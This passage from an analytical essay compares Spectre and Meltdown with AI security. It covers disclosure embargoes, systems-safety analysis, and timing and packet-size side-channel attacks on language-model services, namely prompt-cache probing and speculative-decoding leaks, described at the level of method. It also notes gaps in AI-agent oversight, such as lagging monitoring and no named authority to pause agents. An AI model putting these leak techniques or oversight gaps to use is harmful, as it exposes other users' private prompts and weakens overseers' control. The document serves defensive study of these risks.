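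On 2 December the NSA publicly advised organisations to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, sooner than the companies had expected. It could do so without revealing the weaknesses because the remedy already existed and organisations could adopt it without understanding the flaw. Intel could not do this in 2017 because most of the fixes had not yet been written. For flaws with a known remedy, the cryptography case is the better model, since users can start protecting themselves while the method of attack stays secret. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

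This arrangement answers the main complaint about 2017 but makes Manion's question of which governments to trust more pressing. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has an interest in using early information for attack as well as defence. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported the weaknesses. Others may also be able to find weaknesses, since two companies did so separately and, as the joint statement warns, "American labs are not the only research labs."

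Private companies still choose which other organisations get a head start on fixing flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic had chosen organisations whose software many others depend on, a stronger justification than Intel could offer Joyent, the cloud company it left out. But at first the partners could not share their findings outside the programme.

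Lawmakers and others objected that this could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, Quartz (2026) reported. Financial regulators had privately raised a similar objection because the programme excluded most bank supervisors, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic told Quartz that the partners had wanted confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic allowed partners to share findings with outsiders, including open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure. An organisation outside the programme could then learn of flaws in software that it and a partner both used, but it still could not use the model to search its own software for flaws.

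## Unexamined assumptions between components

An embargo is useful only once someone has found a flaw. Writers on AI also ask why engineers missed Spectre and Meltdown while designing processors and the software that runs on them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies things.) One lesson is that a system built from safe components can still be unsafe. Complete testing, they write, would have revealed two old bugs in Intel's Pentium processors, but to find the leaks from speculative execution, someone first had to state an assumption about how the processor worked.

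The older of the two bugs, FDIV, made the Pentium give slightly wrong answers to some divisions. The other, F00F, is named after the code of an invalid instruction. The processor should have raised an error, but according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, it froze the whole computer, and any user could run the instruction. Both bugs contradicted the processor's specification, so a test with the right inputs could expose them. Engineers could not test every input, since two 64-bit numbers can form more than 10^38 pairs, but they knew what a correct answer looked like. Checking for correct answers could not expose Spectre, because the processor gave the right answer every time.

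Kroll and colleagues mention speculative execution only in a single parenthesis, where they call the leaks "a foreseeable consequence of data owned by parallel-operating executing code". This is only part of the mechanism. Processors work on several instructions at once, and programs on the same machine share caches and predictors. But the attacker and the victim need not run at the same time, and in the JavaScript version of Spectre they shared one process. The leaks arise because the processor does work, discards the results and leaves a trace in the cache. A shared cache is enough for older timing attacks, which reveal what a program actually did, but Spectre and Meltdown also reveal data from the discarded work.

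### What each side took for granted

Operating system and browser developers assumed that work the processor discarded left no trace an attacker could use. Processor designers had promised only correct results, and *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) points out that processors behaved correctly at that level. The traces remained in internal state that the architecture's specification did not cover.

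At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019), Andrew Myers of Cornell University explained that engineers build computers in layers, and that those who work on one layer rely on a specification of the layer below. Before Spectre, engineers generally thought a system was secure if every layer behaved as specified. But the specifications left out how long instructions take, and an attacker can infer secrets from those times.

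For Spectre, then, neither side broke its specification. Meltdown is less clear. The affected chips fail the formal definition of correctness mentioned earlier, but that definition dates from 2025, long after Intel's engineers designed the chips.

Intel had people who knew that caches could leak information. Ernie Brickell, who led its research on cache side channels, also ran a team that reviewed new features for security. He told the workshop that his team did not review features carried over from older chips. Intel had used speculative execution since the 1990s, so the team probably would not have reviewed it.

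### Was the flaw foreseeable?

The record partly supports Kroll and colleagues. In 1973, Butler Lampson described how a program might leak data through channels not intended for communication. In 1995, security researchers who had analysed Intel's 80x86 processors warned that hardware protection received too little scrutiny compared with software. In 2006, Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee showed that speculation and shared caches could create new ways to leak data.

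Ten years later, *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* (Fogh and Gruss, 2016) described how to learn about the kernel by timing prefetch instructions, which ask a processor to load data into the cache early. These instructions do not check permissions. Prefetching a kernel address gave a program no data, but it took between about 181 and 383 clock cycles, depending on how the processor looked up the address. Fogh and Gruss used such differences to work out where Windows 7 had put a kernel driver, although the system randomises these locations to hinder attackers. Intel's manual had advised programmers to prefetch only their own application's memory, but it gave speed, not security, as the reason.

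This attack revealed addresses but not the data stored at them. It was one of several that led to KAISER, the change that later stopped Meltdown. Gruss (2017) posted KAISER to the Linux developers on 4 May 2017, four weeks before Horn emailed the chipmakers. Gruss wrote that many researchers considered the randomisation of kernel addresses basically dead.

Anders Fogh then tried to read the data itself. Fogh (2017), in *Negative Result*, listed four conditions for success:

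1. The processor keeps running ahead after it has detected a forbidden read.
2. The attacker's next instructions run before the processor acts on the error.
3. Those instructions can load data into the cache.
4. The processor gives them the forbidden data.

He tested an Intel i3-5005U. When the instructions after the forbidden read fetched data from his own memory, fetching that data again took about 71 cycles on average, compared with 286 without those instructions. The first three conditions therefore held. To test the fourth, he made sure that the kernel address contained the number 4,096, which should have shifted the cached data by one page. The data did not move, so he concluded that Intel's processor replaced forbidden data with zero. He was probably wrong even about his own chip, since Lipp and colleagues later reported that Intel designs since 2010 were vulnerable.

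Fogh still thought he had opened a "Pandora's box", because the processor kept speculating past the barrier between programs and the kernel. His post appeared eight weeks after Horn's email, too late to give Intel an early warning, but it shows how close a specialist could come to the attack using public knowledge and still miss it.

That near miss supports the opposing view that hindsight makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Processors had used speculative execution for about two decades before anyone is known to have built the full attack. Both the Graz researchers and Horn at first doubted that Meltdown would work. A designer who read the 2006 work could not have known which of the many possible channels would matter. Kroll and colleagues themselves write, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned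 the system. This is hard to reconcile with calling the leaks foreseeable, unless the designers could have foreseen them but did not look.

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the class of flaw with the specific attack. By 2006 engineers could foresee that speculation might leak data through timing. In 2016 people at most suspected that a program could copy the kernel's entire memory this way, and nobody is known to have demonstrated it before 2017. Knowing the class was enough to justify some precautions, such as KAISER, which stopped Meltdown even though its designers had not had that attack in mind, but it was not enough to work out how to stop Spectre.

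A warning about a class of flaw is also easy to put off. John Manferdelli of Northeastern University, who led the workshop's discussion of engineering assumptions, said that companies were very reluctant to slow processors for any reason, and that engineers can measure speed but not security. Before 2017, anyone who wanted to restrict speculative execution would have had to weigh a known loss of speed against an attack that nobody could demonstrate.

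### Tests of models and tests of systems

Kroll and colleagues believe that AI developers rely too much on the safety of individual components. They object to treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety, and to leaving safety to filters and guard models (separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs). Even when a guard model passes its own tests, interactions between the system's parts can still cause harm.

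*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the result as a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a reply appropriate for a crisis. The employee's remark about a stressful moment ends in a formal report. Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault, because the model responded properly to its input.

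Sinha and colleagues agree that safe components can form a vulnerable system, but add that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. Browser makers did something similar after Spectre by giving each website its own process. AI developers can likewise limit what a model can access without waiting for one that never fails.

Work on components is still necessary, since the controls are components too, and a filter that misses most attacks protects little. Kroll and colleagues accept that good components are necessary, and Neumann and Singh want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models. The disagreement is over how much a good test result proves. Adding controls can also create new interactions. Kroll and colleagues follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system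 and keep checking it against that model.

### Leaks from prompt caches

The closest technical parallels to Spectre are in the software that runs language models. Like processors, it uses caching and guessing ahead to run faster, and these are the two techniques behind the processor flaws.

A model has to process a prompt before it can start answering. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of this processing and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer can learn from a fast response what another has recently sent. Testing the model's answers would not reveal this leak, because caching is not supposed to change them.

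Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, playing the attacker, sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent, and the researchers measured how soon the answer started. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. For the chat models, each test cost less than $9.

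Tests found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, all customers shared the cache. OpenAI's leak affected a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, not the chat model tested. On a measure combining the share of cached prompts an attacker would detect with the share of detections that would be correct, most services scored around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

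Gu and colleagues compare this leak to Spectre and Meltdown, but prompt caching involves no discarded work, and the attack is much weaker than Meltdown. An attacker can check a guess about someone's prompt but cannot read the prompt directly. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts one token at a time and failed because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each attempt also added their own guess to the cache, which spoiled later measurements. They thought a standard form with a few private details filled in might be an easier target.

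The leak was also easier to fix. A provider can give each user a separate cache and keep most of the speed gain, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes.

Even separate caches depend on an assumption about who counts as a customer. Many developers reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. If the gateway uses one account for all its customers, a provider that separates caches by account may treat those customers as a single organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether this happens at OpenRouter, a large gateway. If it does, customers could learn about one another's prompts even though the provider kept accounts' caches separate as promised and the gateway forwarded every request correctly.

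### Leaks from speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is the counterpart of speculative execution in language models. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. The system keeps the correct guesses and discards the rest. In the standard version, users get the same quality of text as from the large model alone, but sooner. Predictable text produces more correct guesses, so it arrives faster and in larger groups of tokens, and someone watching the encrypted connection can see this pattern.

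Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showed in 2024 that such timing differences can reveal information about users' queries, as *Speedbumps* (2026) recounts. Their attacks worked on commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude, but delays elsewhere on the network can obscure the signal. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) recognises prompts and responses from packet sizes, which do not depend on those delays. Even when every token was padded to the same length, the attack identified the text more than half the time, because the number of tokens in each packet still varied. A provider that added padding after Whisper Leak, the attack on chatbot traffic described earlier, could therefore still be vulnerable to this attack.

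Some systems take their guesses from a store of documents instead of a small model. The pattern of correct guesses can then reveal what the store contains. Of these leaks, this one is the most similar to Spectre, because the attacker learns about data that the system was never meant to show. The other attacks reveal only what is passing over a connection the attacker can already watch.

Providers can turn speculative decoding off, but their models would then respond more slowly, and other timing leaks would remain. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an attack based on the number of tokens in an answer, which affects how long the answer takes. That leak is much harder to remove because language models normally generate text one token at a time.

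### Finding assumptions before attackers do

Kroll and colleagues suggest adapting Leveson's STAMP method. Analysts map a system, including its managers and regulators, to show who or what controls each part and what feedback each controller receives. They then search the map for ways the system could reach a dangerous state even if no part fails. Engineers have used STAMP in other industries, but Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether it will work for AI, since a model learns much of its behaviour from data instead of following a written specification. They also warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for proof that a system is safe.

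Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried three methods of this kind on an imaginary AI company that uses AI agents to write its code. They based the company on public documents from real developers. One method alone revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents allowed monitoring to lag by 30 minutes, in which time an agent can do a great deal. The documents also named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it, and did not specify who had authority to pause an agent.

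These are gaps in what companies publish, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have filled them internally. They also expect other analysts to draw different maps and find different hazards. The study shows that the methods raise useful questions about AI companies, but does not show that answering them prevents accidents. The maps were too general to show a timing leak in a shared cache. An analyst would find such a leak only by including time among the ways one part can affect another.

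Hardware researchers have a more precise method, the hardware-software contract. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to specify what a processor may reveal through its side channels as well as what it must compute. The contract lists what an attacker may learn from each instruction, such as which address a program reads. If two runs of a program reveal the same information under the contract, an attacker who watches the hardware must be unable to tell them apart.

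In Spectre's bounds-check example, suppose the secret byte is 84 in one run and 85 in another, and the attacker supplies a number beyond the end of the list. Without speculation, the check fails both times and the program reads nothing, so a contract based on ordinary execution requires the two runs to look the same. On a vulnerable processor, page 84 enters the cache in one run and page 85 in the other. This breaks the contract even though both runs produce the correct result, so a test against the contract can detect the flaw, as a test could have detected FDIV.

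*Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies this idea to processor designs before manufacture, by running many generated test programs. Myers had earlier built two simple processors with a related method, in which engineers label secret data in the design and a tool rejects any design that lets the data affect timing. The tool found timing leaks in a mild form of speculation on one of them, and the protection reduced speed only slightly. No one had yet shown that the method could handle a modern commercial processor, and Brickell and another speaker doubted that full formal verification would be possible. Researchers are still working on the theory, for example in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026).

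A published caching policy can serve as a simple contract for an AI service. Gu and colleagues recommend that providers disclose which customers share a cache. A company could then set up a separate organisation for staff who handle confidential data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already stated that their chat models shared caches within an organisation but not between organisations, and the audit found the same. Outsiders could check this promise for a few dollars because it specified what one customer might learn about another. But the audit covered only prompt caching. Customers would need similar promises and tests for speculative decoding and any other technique that makes response times depend on private data.
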